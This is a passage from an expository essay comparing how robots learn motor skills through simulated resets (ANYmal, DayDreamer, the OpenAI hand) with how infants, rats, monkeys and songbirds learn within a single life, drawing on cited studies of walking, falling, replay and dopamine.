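In simulated tests under changing conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time, almost as often as a policy that knew the true conditions (76.2%). Without estimates of the conditions, the same policy succeeded 52.1% of the time, and a policy trained to handle all conditions without identifying them succeeded 62.4% of the time. The real robot crossed an oily sheet with plastic over its feet in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training included no stairs.

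The OpenAI hand learned to adapt without a separate estimator because its network had a memory. In simulation, its first few turns of the cube were slow, but later ones took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the memory partway through, the hand slowed down and then sped up again. They could also tell from the memory's contents, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

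Both robots therefore learn from a single stream of experience while they work, but only in working memory. Their parameters stay fixed, and the A1 soon loses its half-second record of slippery ground. Their ability to learn so quickly also came from resets, since training a network to recognize slipping took a great many simulated runs in known conditions. Kumar and colleagues chose simulation because a robot may damage itself if it gathers even a few minutes of its own data on rocky ground before it can walk there.

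### From walking to table tennis

By 2025, companies were training humanoids in the same way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how thousands of simulated copies of the Figure 02 robot, each with different physical properties, gathered years of experience in a few hours. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) used 4,096 copies to teach one humanoid to pick up and carry loads, then trained pairs. The researchers then used the same policies in teams of three or more without further training. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild AI's robots learned to play real football through drills based on human movements, followed by more than 140 years of simulated play against themselves.

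Table tennis allows a direct comparison with people. Sony's robot arm Ace learned in simulation and then played under official rules. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, but it has since beaten professionals, according to Particle News' *Sony's Ace Robot Reaches Expert-Level Table Tennis With Wins Over Pros*. Besides what it learned, Ace has the advantage of nine cameras around the table and a reaction time that Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives as 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players.

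Handling everyday objects transfers less reliably to real robots. In *HUMANO* (2026), a test of humanoids on tasks such as picking up an apple or pushing a chair, the best system succeeded in 72.5% of simulated attempts but only 45% of real ones. It learned from simulated demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the drop reflects differences between the simulator and the world more than any effect of resets. Despite such differences, in *Zero-HLM* (2026), humanoids trained only on simulated data did better on three long tasks than humanoids trained on real data.

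### Learning on the real machine

Some robots learn on their own bodies, without a simulator. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put an untrained A1 robot on its back and let it learn for an hour. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and was walking by the end of the hour. The researchers then began pushing it with a pole, and within 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. When it reached the edge of the room, people moved it without changing its pose.

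| Robot | What it learned | Experience | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Walking on stairs and rough ground | 34 days, simulated | Under 20 minutes |
| A1 with RMA | Walking with varied loads and friction | About 139 days, simulated | About 24 hours |
| OpenAI's hand | Turning a Rubik's cube | About 13,000 years, simulated | Several months |
| A1 with DayDreamer | Rolling over, standing, walking | 1 hour, real | 1 hour |

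The table shows that a robot can learn to walk on a flat floor without thousands of simulated copies. However, the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and the DayDreamer result comes from a single run.

DayDreamer's robot did use branches, but imagined ones. It learned a model of its own body and surroundings, much as MuZero learns a model of a game, and its policy practised on the model's predicted continuations of past moments, each less than a second long. When trained with a standard method that had no such model, the robot learned to roll over but not to stand or walk, and people had to untangle its legs. But imagined branches do not seem to be essential. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) taught a real robot to walk without a learned model in about 20 minutes, including the time spent resetting and turning it.

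Researchers have since tried harder tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learned to dribble a ball into a goal on a small pitch and scored its first goal within 10 minutes. A robot using another learning method took 20 minutes, and one that only imitated examples never scored.

Training a physical robot takes a lot of human attention. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system that starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then relies on people to step in during practice. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "human bottleneck", since supervisors get tired and are expensive, and try to train a robot with one demonstration and no supervisor. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) argues that a robot choosing what to practise next should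 also consider the time and wear each attempt involves. Simulated copies can practise without human supervision or the time and wear of physical attempts.

### A body is not a biography

Animals differ from language models in having a body and in having only one life. These are separate differences, since a robot can have a body without being limited to one life. ANYmal has legs, weight and motors that wear out. If it misses a step, it really falls, and the world keeps changing while its network calculates. To protect their A1 robot, Kumar and colleagues stopped testing a method on it after two trials if the method failed badly. Yet ANYmal, unlike any animal, learned to walk from 4,096 simulated bodies at once, many of which fell and reappeared upright.

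The simulated copies of ANYmal had bodies with limbs, subject to friction and gravity, which is a good reason to think that having a body shaped the robot's skill. But its experience still came from thousands of separate runs rather than a single life.

Restarts can affect which skills a robot learns. A simulated ANYmal restarts as soon as its body touches the ground, so its policy never practises getting up. DayDreamer's robot had to learn to get up because nobody set it upright. Resets can also be used to teach this skill. Peng and colleagues trained characters to get up by starting attempts on the ground, and a combined controller then switched to that skill after a fall. The simulated ANYmal doesn't learn to get up because its training leaves out the states where it would practise, which can also happen in a single life.

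If learning from restarts makes a competence different in kind, then ANYmal's walking is different in kind from a dog's, and the objection applies to ANYmal as much as to a language model. Putting a language model into a robot would not answer the objection. But the objection would not apply to a program without a body if the program learned, for example, by trading on a live market that never returns to an earlier state.

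## How infants learn to walk in one life

An infant learns to walk in one body and without resets, but still gets a lot of practice. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and her team at New York University measured how much. Earlier researchers had coaxed infants along a straight path, whereas Adolph's team let them play. The team filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months in a playroom with a caregiver, according to Jarrett's *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (2012).

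Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps, 701 metres and 17 falls an hour, although they were moving for only about a third of that time. Over six hours, roughly half of a toddler's waking day, this would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

New walkers fall even more often, so it is odd that good crawlers start walking at all. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares crawlers with new walkers at 12 months. The last two rows of the table are derived from the others.

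| Per hour of play | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in motion | 20% | 33% |
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Steps per fall | 37 | 46 |
| Distance per fall | 6 m | 9 m |

New walkers fall nearly twice as often as crawlers because they move more. For the distance they cover, walking is no riskier than crawling.

A single life can therefore include many attempts at walking. The simulated copies of the robot ANYmal gathered a total of 34 days of experience, or about 820 hours. An infant who plays for six hours a day and moves for a third of that time would need about 14 months to match them, but infants can race across the floor after a few months of walking. By this estimate, the robot needed several times as much practice as an infant. The comparison is rough because ANYmal has four legs and its network started untrained,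 whereas infants start kicking before birth.

The infant's attempts also differ from the robot's in that nobody plans them. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, report that 30–50% of walking bouts last only one to three steps. About 73% of paths are curved, and 82% of bouts include backward and sideways steps. Only about 40% of bouts take the infant to a recognisable destination, and many end in the middle of the room. Experienced walkers wander like this as much as new ones do, so poor balance is not the reason.

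### No step happens twice

The Soviet neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein (1896–1966) called practice "repetition without repetition". He was arguing against followers of Ivan Pavlov, who believed that a given nerve signal always produces the same movement and that practice strengthens the connection. *Repetition without Repetition* (2011), an article explaining Bernstein's ideas to musicians, gives two reasons this can't be right. A muscle's pull depends on how stretched it is and how fast its length is changing, so the same signal can produce different forces. The same force can also produce different movements, because outside forces, such as wind or the rolling of a boat, may also act on the arm.

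An infant who exactly repeated the nerve signals from their last good step would therefore soon fall over. Practice has to improve the infant's ability to find a movement that works under the present conditions. Skilled adults also adapt their movements in this way. *Repetition Without Repetition* (Ranganathan, Lee and Newell, 2020) mentions Bernstein's study of expert blacksmiths, whose movements varied from one blow to the next, and describes expert shooters, whose wrists compensate for movements of the shoulder to keep the hand steady.

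Even careful repetition may rehearse the wrong movement. Bernstein and a colleague recorded fourteen virtuoso pianists playing repeated octaves at changing speeds and found that they used different movements for slow, medium and fast playing, so a pianist who slows a passage down to practise it is partly practising a different movement.

An infant's body also changes during learning. *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World* (Cole and Adolph, 2023) reports that infants grow in bursts of 0.5 to 2 cm in a single day, separated by pauses of 2 to 63 days. A thin disposable nappy sets an infant's gait back by the equivalent of five weeks' experience compared with walking naked, and a bulky cloth nappy sets it back by eight weeks. Infants also carry things in about a third of their walking bouts, which shifts their centre of mass.

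Bernstein's argument is about the difference between a policy and a fixed list of actions, such as one of Go-Explore's recorded routes. A policy that responds to the current state already does what Bernstein describes, so the argument doesn't show that bodies learn in a way machines can't. Trainers who use domain randomization deliberately vary the simulated body and ground, and infants get similar variation without anyone arranging it. But an infant has only one body and can't go back to last week's height to find out whether a new way of stepping is better or merely suits longer legs.

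### Good crawlers and reckless walkers

An infant's earlier experience sometimes fails to help where it seems most relevant. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) reviews experiments on a walkway with an adjustable slope. Over dozens of trials, researchers found the steepest slope each infant could manage, then checked whether the infant attempted steeper ones. An experimenter caught infants who fell.

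In their first weeks of crawling, infants plunged straight down slopes that were too steep for them to crawl down. By 12 months, experienced crawlers could tell safe slopes from risky ones to within 2 degrees. But when infants began to walk, they became reckless again. According to Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, new walkers stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75% of trials and over a 90-centimetre drop in 50%.

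New walkers avoided a 36-degree slope when they were crawling, then tried to walk down it moments later. When experimenters placed them on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell. Being caught whenever they fell probably doesn't explain the difference, since someone would have caught them when they crawled, too.

Other changes of posture had the same effect. Nine-month-old infants who judged a gap well while sitting fell into it repeatedly when crawling. Infants who could walk sideways while holding a rail judged precisely how far they could reach across a gap in the rail, but stepped into a 90-centimetre gap in the floor. Adolph found that learning took just as long in the new posture as in the old one.

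Within a familiar posture, however, infants adapt quickly to new conditions. Experienced walkers judged slopes, gaps and bridges well on their first encounter. When researchers loaded them with lead-weighted shoulder packs, the steepest slope they could manage fell by 4 to 5 degrees, and they became correspondingly more cautious. Adolph calls this "learning to learn", a phrase from the psychologist Harry Harlow. Infants learn to look, touch and sway in ways that reveal whether they can keep their balance, rather than memorising that slopes are dangerous, which would soon be out of date as their bodies grow. Each posture uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground, so they have to learn these checks again for each one.

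These findings count against the view that a continuous life automatically builds each skill on the last. New walkers have months of experience at the edges of slopes, gained with the same brain in the same world, but at first they make little use of it. To build on past experience, a learner evidently has to recognise which parts of it apply as well as retain it.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether the order of learning matters. Infants in some cultures skip crawling or start it only after walking, as Adolph and colleagues point out, so crawling is not a necessary step. But it may still help with walking in ways the slope experiments didn't measure, such as by building strength. Those experiments tested judgement at an edge and did not assign infants to learn in different orders. Infants also keep the older skill, since experienced walkers go back to crawling when a slope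 is too steep to walk down. It's unclear whether any of this comes from having only one life. A robot that learned to crawl and then to walk might misjudge slopes in the same way, no matter how many times it was reset.

### Why falling is cheap

Unlike a simulated robot, an infant can get hurt in a fall, but Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking and falling* that most falls do little harm. Infants are short, light and slow, so their falls involve about an eighteenth of the energy they would at adult size and speed. Infants also grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands, and they mostly land on well-padded parts of the body.

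After a fall, infants rarely cry and usually return to play within two seconds. They then move as much as before and don't avoid the toys or places involved in the fall. About 3% of infants have a fall that needs medical attention.

This applies mainly to falls from the infant's own height onto an ordinary floor. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda point out that falling is a leading cause of injury and death among toddlers, and Ossmy and colleagues attribute the injuries mainly to falls from greater heights, such as stairs and balconies. Adults therefore help limit the harm from falling by keeping toddlers away from such places.

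A floor and a light body let an infant fall and try again within seconds, which provides part of the benefit of a reset. But the infant can't compare two actions from the same state, and unlike the simulated ANYmal robot, it has to get up after a fall.

Infants may also be slower to avoid falls because they have little to fear from them. In Joh and Adolph's *Learning from falling* (2006), adults and children aged 15 to 39 months walked into a soft foam pit with distinctive markings. Adults typically needed one fall to learn to avoid it and children in all five age groups needed several, although more of the older children learned from one. But children who fall in again may still have learned something. Ossmy and colleagues describe another experiment in which infants who had repeatedly fallen into such a pit touched the foam more and hesitated longer before crossing.

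### Footballers trained on infants' paths

Infants' winding paths might be good practice for walking, or they might just be a by-product of play. Nobody can raise a group of infants to walk only in straight lines, so *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) used simulated robots instead. The robots were modelled on the Nao, a 57 cm humanoid, and could already walk slowly. Training adjusted 25 numbers in their walking program, such as the maximum step size and how high to lift the foot. It rewarded robots for covering ground towards a series of targets and penalised them for falling or overshooting a stop.

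One group of robots followed the recorded paths of 15 infants, using four minutes from each. Three other groups walked in squares, circles or straight lines, and a fifth had no training. The researchers then made each group into a football team of eleven. The teams differed only in how they walked, and every pair played 1,000 matches.

| Training | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
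| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The infant-trained team may have won because it had practised the right movements, rather than because its training was varied. Football requires sharp turns and sideways steps, which infants' paths contain and straight lines don't. The infant course also lasted an hour, compared with a minute and a half for the straight-line course.

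A second tournament partly deals with these objections. The researchers sorted 75 other infants into five groups according to how their paths varied, and made an hour-long course from each group. The robots trained on the course that varied a lot in every respect (the shape of the path, the direction and number of steps, and the number of stops) won 3,420 of their 5,000 matches and lost 54. The weakest infant-trained team, whose course had little variety in shape or length, won 912. All five teams did better than a team trained on straight lines, which never won a match.

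The number of matches makes these results look more certain than they are. Every player in a team used the same trained settings, and Ossmy and colleagues report a single set for each course. From thousands of matches, the researchers can tell precisely which settings play better football, but not how much repeating the training would have changed the settings.

### Changing the penalty for a fall

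The 2024 experiment did repeat the training many times. Ossmy and colleagues wanted to know whether infants learn well because falls have little consequence for them, or whether a harsher penalty would teach them faster. They used the same kind of robot and five hour-long courses from the earlier experiment, but varied the penalty for falling between 0, 2.5, 5 (the standard value), 10 and 500 points. After training, each robot walked for an hour on either its own course or one of the other four. There were 100 independent trainings for each combination of course, penalty and test, for a total of 5 × 5 × 5 × 100 = 12,500 trainings.

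Robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest, and those trained with the largest penalty did worst. In eight of ten comparisons between penalties, the lower penalty helped more on unfamiliar courses than on the training course. The robots trained without a penalty scored best even when each fall deducted the standard five points. This is probably because a heavy penalty steers training away from any way of walking that causes falls early on, including some that would have worked well after further adjustment.

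The effect was consistent but small. The paper's statistics imply that the penalty accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far robots walked on their own courses, even though the largest penalty was 100 times the standard one. Even with a penalty of zero, a robot that fell lost time in which it could have earned reward by walking. A learner can have too little reason to avoid failure if it still gets rewarded afterwards, as Peng and colleagues' miming characters did.

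Ossmy and colleagues suggest that infants stay motivated to practise because falling has mild consequences. Their observations of infants fit this idea, but their simulations can't test it, because every robot completed its training however large the penalty for falling. The robots' improvement must have another cause, such as a wider search for good ways of walking. Infants may benefit from both the motivation and the wider search.

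The researchers explain that the ideal test would need a standard baby who could learn to walk under one penalty, then "start afresh under another penalty condition". The same problem arose with Holland's fourth grader. Researchers can reset a simulated robot to its original settings, including the parameters that training changed. The best experimental evidence that a low penalty for falling helps a learner with one life therefore comes from robots that had thousands of lives. How far this evidence applies to infants depends on how closely their learning resembles adjusting 24 numbers in a body that never grows.

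### Repeated and varied practice in adults

Experiments can vary how adults practise under controlled conditions, and the results are less one-sided than those from the robot football. *Mindful movement and skilled attention* describes an experiment where people learned a sequence on a five-button keyboard. They could transfer some of the skill to the other hand after an hour's practice, but little or none after five weeks. This suggests that long repetition ties a skill to one way of performing it. But the experiment compared a little repetition with a lot, so it doesn't show that varied practice would have kept the skill transferable.

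In an experiment that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, people practised intercepting a target without any variation in the task. They could then adapt to obstacles in different positions, although they had not practised with them. The researchers conclude that people can become flexible without directly practising different solutions, at least when the change is small.

*Practicing for the unexpected*, a paper on expert musicians, notes that high variability can impair learning. It recommends having more than one workable way to play a passage instead of varying everything. More variable movement also doesn't always mean more exploration. Ranganathan and colleagues cite research on a new movement task in which children explored less than adults because they varied their movements mostly along a single pattern of coordination, even though children's movements are generally more variable.

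Infants stop, turn and step sideways from their first days of walking. Bernstein thought that such variety should come later. In his somewhat idealised account, a learner first repeats a simplified task with as little variation as possible, until lower parts of the brain can handle it automatically, and only then practises under varied conditions.

What a learner already knows may explain some of these differences. The robots trained on straight lines had no other practice at turning, which football constantly requires. The adults who coped with new obstacles after unvaried practice already had years of varied experience reaching around things.

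## How animals approximate a second try

An infant's brain might make up for the lack of resets by trying out alternatives without moving the body, or by comparing a fall with hundreds of similar steps. The infant can also learn from people who have walked for years. Animals have several such substitutes for a reset, which differ in where the information about the alternative comes from.

### Sweeps along both corridors

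A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains neurons called *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out where the rat is from their activity alone. Sometimes the activity matches a place where the rat isn't. The neuroscientists Adam Johnson and David Redish found that while a rat hesitates at a choice point, the activity can sweep ahead along one possible path and then the other.

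According to the science magazine Nautilus, the pair did not investigate whether the left and right sweeps came in a particular order. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the sweeps often alternated. The activity switched between the two upcoming paths about eight times a second, so it represented both within a quarter of a second.

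These sweeps look like two branches from the same junction. However, a sweep along a path helps with a choice only if the brain also evaluates where the path leads, and newer evidence suggests that many sweeps have a different purpose. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of platforms. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. The route is indirect, so the rat often faces or moves away from the goal. The sweeps still pointed mostly towards the goal, more strongly before correct choices than before incorrect ones.

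But during the wait, the rat couldn't know which two platforms would rise, and the direction of a sweep didn't predict which way the rat moved next. The sweeps seem to track the goal's location, which would help with any pair of platforms, rather than compare two options. They may not cause the better choices, since a clear memory of the goal might produce both the sweeps and the better choices.

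### Replay during pauses

When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells also fire in rapid sequences that correspond to whole routes. Researchers call this *replay*, although the rat has never taken some of these routes. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a 2026 review by Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, cites examples including shortcuts to a reward and paths to future goals.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) uses a neural network to study how such sequences could help. The network moves through a maze of 16 squares, where the walls and goal change every 20 seconds. At each point it can either take a real step, which uses 400 milliseconds, or simulate up to eight steps with its own policy and a learned model of the maze, which uses 120. The more simulated runs the network made after first finding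 the goal, the fewer steps it needed to get back there.

When a simulated run reached the goal, the network became more likely to take that run's first step in reality, and when the run failed, it became less likely to. A GRPO update has a similar effect, but it changes the model's parameters. In this network the parameters stayed fixed, and the simulation's result affected only working memory.

Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed recordings from 37 sessions in which rats had to keep returning to a home location. The replays passed through walls less often than chance would predict. A replay's first step matched the rat's next step more often when the replay led to the goal, and when a rat made several replays in one pause, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal. Neither pattern appeared on trips where the rat didn't know where the reward was.

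One would expect this if rats were trying out routes and improving their policy, but there are other explanations. A rat may already have decided where to go before the replay. It may also stop replaying after a success, which would make the last replay in a series more likely to be successful. Jensen and colleagues could rule this out in their network but not in the rats.

Nalluru and colleagues also describe a study that related the content of waking replay to rats' past and future choices and found no link to the next choice. The rats replayed places where they had once found a reward and places they had not visited recently, which suggests that replay maintains old memories. Replay does seem to matter for learning, since disrupting the bursts of activity in which it occurs impairs learning and memory. Researchers still dispute whether rats use replay to compare their immediate options.

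### What an imagined branch can contain

The simulated runs gave Jensen and colleagues' network no information that it didn't already have. The same limit applies to a rat's imagined routes, and to MuZero when it searches in a learned model. Suppose the flap opens after 60% of left turns, but a rat that was lucky early on expects 90%. If it imagines a thousand left turns, the flap will open in about 900 of them. Imagining more turns would make the average more precise, but it would still settle at 90%. Ten real left turns would do more to correct the rat's mistake.

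Imagining is still useful because an animal hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A rat that learns one day that a tunnel leads to a junction, and the next day that the junction leads to cheese, can combine the two into a route it has never run. Experiments on people suggest that replay helps with this kind of inference. Researchers can bring back a particular memory by presenting a cue that the person has learned to associate with it. Nalluru and colleagues report that people given such cues while resting became more accurate at inferring the value of an outcome, but no better at tasks that relied directly on past experience.

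Imagined branches can also help an animal decide which real attempt to make. In the computer model in *Exploring replay*, an agent doesn't know whether barriers block a corridor that might lead towards the goal. It simulates finding the corridor open, which raises the value of going to look, but it still has to go there to find out.

### Rewards an animal could have had

Sometimes the outcome of one choice also reveals what a different choice would have brought. In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007), 54 people repeatedly decided how much to invest in a market while a scanner measured their brain activity. If someone invests 20 of their 100 dollars and the market rises by 10%, they earn 2 dollars and can work out that investing everything would have earned 10. The researchers called signals based on such missed outcomes *fictive*. These signals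 strongly predicted how people changed their investments, and they correlated with activity in brain areas that respond to dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward.

The investor can work out what another bet would have earned from the same market movement. In this respect, the investor is better off than a language model in training, which gets fresh random draws for every answer. Holland's problem still applies because the other bet was never made, so the investor has to assume that their own bet didn't move the market. That assumption is reasonable for a small sum.

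Monkeys also learn from rewards they missed. *Learning*, a short review, describes an experiment in which macaques played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The monkeys changed their play in response to what another move would have won, and neurons in two frontal brain areas responded to these missed rewards. Benjamin Hayden and colleagues found neurons in a third area, the anterior cingulate cortex, that represented received and missed rewards in a common form.

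Monkeys can treat seeing an option's outcome as a substitute for trying it. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* reports that when trying another option could help with later choices, monkeys relied less on the one that seemed best. This exploration disappeared when the experimenters showed them the outcome of the option they hadn't chosen.

However, brains don't process the outcomes of chosen and rejected options as evenly as GRPO processes the answers in a group. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found that people learned more from good outcomes of the option they chose and from bad outcomes of the one they rejected. This bias can leave a learner believing that it chose well when a neutral comparison would show otherwise. In *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network*, Boorman, Behrens and Rushworth (2011) gave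 people three options and found that an area at the front of the brain tracked the evidence for only the better of the two rejected options.

A revealed reward also covers only one step. The macaque can tell that paper would have won this round, but not how the rest of the game would have gone if it had played paper, which a rollout would show.

In ordinary life, even the outcome of the choice an animal made may arrive only after it has made other choices. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) studied how people deal with this. Twenty participants chose between two shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In the harder condition, they saw the result of a choice only after making the next one.

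Participants mostly credited the right choice in both conditions. In the easier one, when a result appeared, activity in the hippocampus and an area above the eyes contained information about the choice that had caused it. In the harder one, activity in an area further forward contained information about the earlier choice until its result appeared. The more clearly it did so, the more clearly the choice reappeared in the activity of the other two areas.

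People evidently have a more selective method than an eligibility trace, which would have given most of the credit to the more recent choice. But the participants knew from the on-screen instructions which choice each result belonged to, so they had to remember the cause but not discover it. A trainer can discover an unknown cause by restarting an attempt from the middle.

### Thousands of attempts at one syllable

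Young zebra finches come closer than most animals to repeating an attempt. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises on his own until he can copy it. Nautilus reports that the birds repeat the song up to 10,000 times a day. Nobody rewards them for getting it right, so they have to judge each attempt themselves. A syllable is unusually easy to repeat because it lasts only a fraction of a second and how it sounds depends almost entirely on the bird, whereas an infant's step also depends on the floor.

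In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) tested how the brain evaluates these attempts. They recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing sounds that made some syllables seem wrong to the bird. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable. When the bird expected a distortion and none came, the neurons became more active at that moment in the song.

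A further test showed that the neurons compare a syllable with what the bird has come to expect. The researchers distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20% of the time (Simons Foundation, *How Practice Makes Perfect*, 2017). The neurons responded more strongly to a clean version of the first syllable than to a clean version of the second. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so a clean version beats expectations by 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.2 for the second. If the neurons had compared each syllable only with the tutor's song, they should have responded equally to both clean versions.

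Subtracting the expected score is the same as subtracting a baseline. The bird's expectation comes from its recent practice, so it resembles the running counts in SPO more than the mean of a GRPO group. The answers in a GRPO group all come from the same fixed model.

The same system seems to guide the original learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, studied young finches still learning their song. Dopamine rose during successful attempts and fell during unsuccessful ones, according to the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025). A 2025 review, *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, reports that removing dopamine from the song-learning area of a young bird's brain leads to a poorer copy of the tutor's song. Qi,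 Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found that young birds need acetylcholine, another signalling chemical, as well as dopamine, although only dopamine tracked how well they had learned to sing.

Each attempt can change the bird, so the next attempt comes from a slightly different bird. This violates Holland's assumption of causal transience, though only slightly from one song to the next. Over weeks, the changes add up and affect the dopamine signal as well as the singing. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reanalysed Qi and colleagues' data and found that birds about 89 days old had a dopamine signal at the start of the song that was absent at 70 days.

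A songbird can't make two attempts from exactly the same state, but it can still work out which small variations improve a syllable. Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time* reports tens or hundreds of thousands of attempts, so accidental differences between them should largely average out. Near-repeats help much less with choices that an animal makes only a few times in its life, such as where to settle.

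### Learning from others' attempts

The young finch also benefits from another bird's practice. His tutor once made thousands of poor attempts, and the pupil hears only the finished song. This gives him a song to copy, so he doesn't have to invent one. He still has to learn through his own practice how to move his muscles to produce it.

People can also learn from words. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, 94 people could do the maze task as soon as they had read the instructions, whereas the network had trained on eight million episodes. The instructions alone don't explain the difference, because the people had also spent their lives finding their way around. But a few sentences did let them use what someone else knew about the task, much as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas without playing its games.

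People sometimes copy others without learning from their results. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, pairs of people played an investment game similar to the earlier one. Each player first saw what the market had done, which was enough to calculate the result of any bet, and then saw how much their partner had invested. The partner's bet added no information about what would have paid off, but it still influenced the player's next bet. The effect disappeared when the partner was a computer making random bets. People seem to pay attention to other people's choices even when they have nothing to learn from them, perhaps because those choices are usually informative in ordinary life.

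### Same genes, separate learners

Animals with nearly identical genes can come to behave differently even in very similar surroundings, so clones only approximate a set of branches. The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces by cloning, so a mother and her daughters have practically the same genes. In 2017, David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported that mollies separated at birth and raised in nearly identical tanks still developed lasting differences in behaviour. In 2013, Julia Freund and colleagues described 40 mice from an inbred strain, almost identical genetically, that lived together in a large enclosure for three months. Over that time, the mice increasingly differed in how widely they roamed.

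These animals did not begin in exactly the same state, since even clones differ slightly at birth. Small differences can also grow, as when a mouse that explores a little more finds more to explore. Clones are still useful to researchers because comparing groups of them removes most genetic differences from the result. But a molly learns nothing from what happens in the next tank, so a hundred clones would each have to discover separately that a certain food is bitter. The simulated ANYmals, by contrast, shared one network, so each copy soon benefited from the others' falls.

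### A learner across lifetimes

Natural selection combines the results of many lives. A foal can stand within hours of birth because selection has favoured foals that could. But what a mare learns about a field does not enter her genes, so her foal has to learn it too.

Each life also provides very little information for selection to act on. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe selection's criterion as survival to reproductive age, with no error signal to show what should change. If a foal dies, its genes don't record whether its legs, its eyesight or the weather caused the death. The next generation can't start from the same world either, because organisms change their surroundings and other species evolve.

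Selection can, however, shape what an animal finds rewarding, and so influence what it learns. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) turns this idea into a model with two learners. The inner learner begins each life with an untrained policy and improves it by pursuing an internal reward, such as one for visiting new places. The outer learner adjusts this internal reward over many lives so that the inner learner collects as much real reward as possible over a whole lifetime:

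lifetime return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹*r*ᵀ

Here *r* is the real reward at each step, *T* is the number of steps in the life, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Counting rewards over a lifetime can make curiosity worthwhile. Suppose a rat will enter a maze ten times. One corridor always has a crumb worth 0.5 points. Another has cheese worth 1 point on every visit in 30% of mazes and is always empty in the rest. On a single visit, the unknown corridor is worth 0.3 points on average, so the crumb is the better choice. Over ten visits with no discounting, a rat that always takes the crumb gets 5 points. A rat that tries the other corridor first gets 10 points if the cheese is there and 4.5 if it isn't, an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15.

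The outer learner can therefore learn over many lives that an urge to check new corridors is useful, but it can't pass on where the cheese is, because that differs from one life to the next.

*Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* applies a similar two-learner model to single lives. The agent explored early in life and relied more on habit later, and it did better than agents with simple hand-written rules for motivation. People seem to change similarly. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Nussenbaum and Hartley in which the models that best fit children's choices explored more than those that best fit adults'.

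These models explain how an animal with only one life might start with good learning habits, but they rely on an outer learner that gets resets. In the 2019 model, the outer learner measures each lifetime's reward and uses it to calculate how to improve the internal reward. Natural selection does this much more crudely, so the models show what selection could achieve in principle, not how quickly.

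Hamidi and Deacon also discuss theories in which something like selection happens inside one brain, with patterns of neural activity competing and the better ones being copied with variations. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical. Even if the theories are right, this competition would let an animal consider more candidate solutions but would not add any real outcomes from other branches.

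### What only machines have

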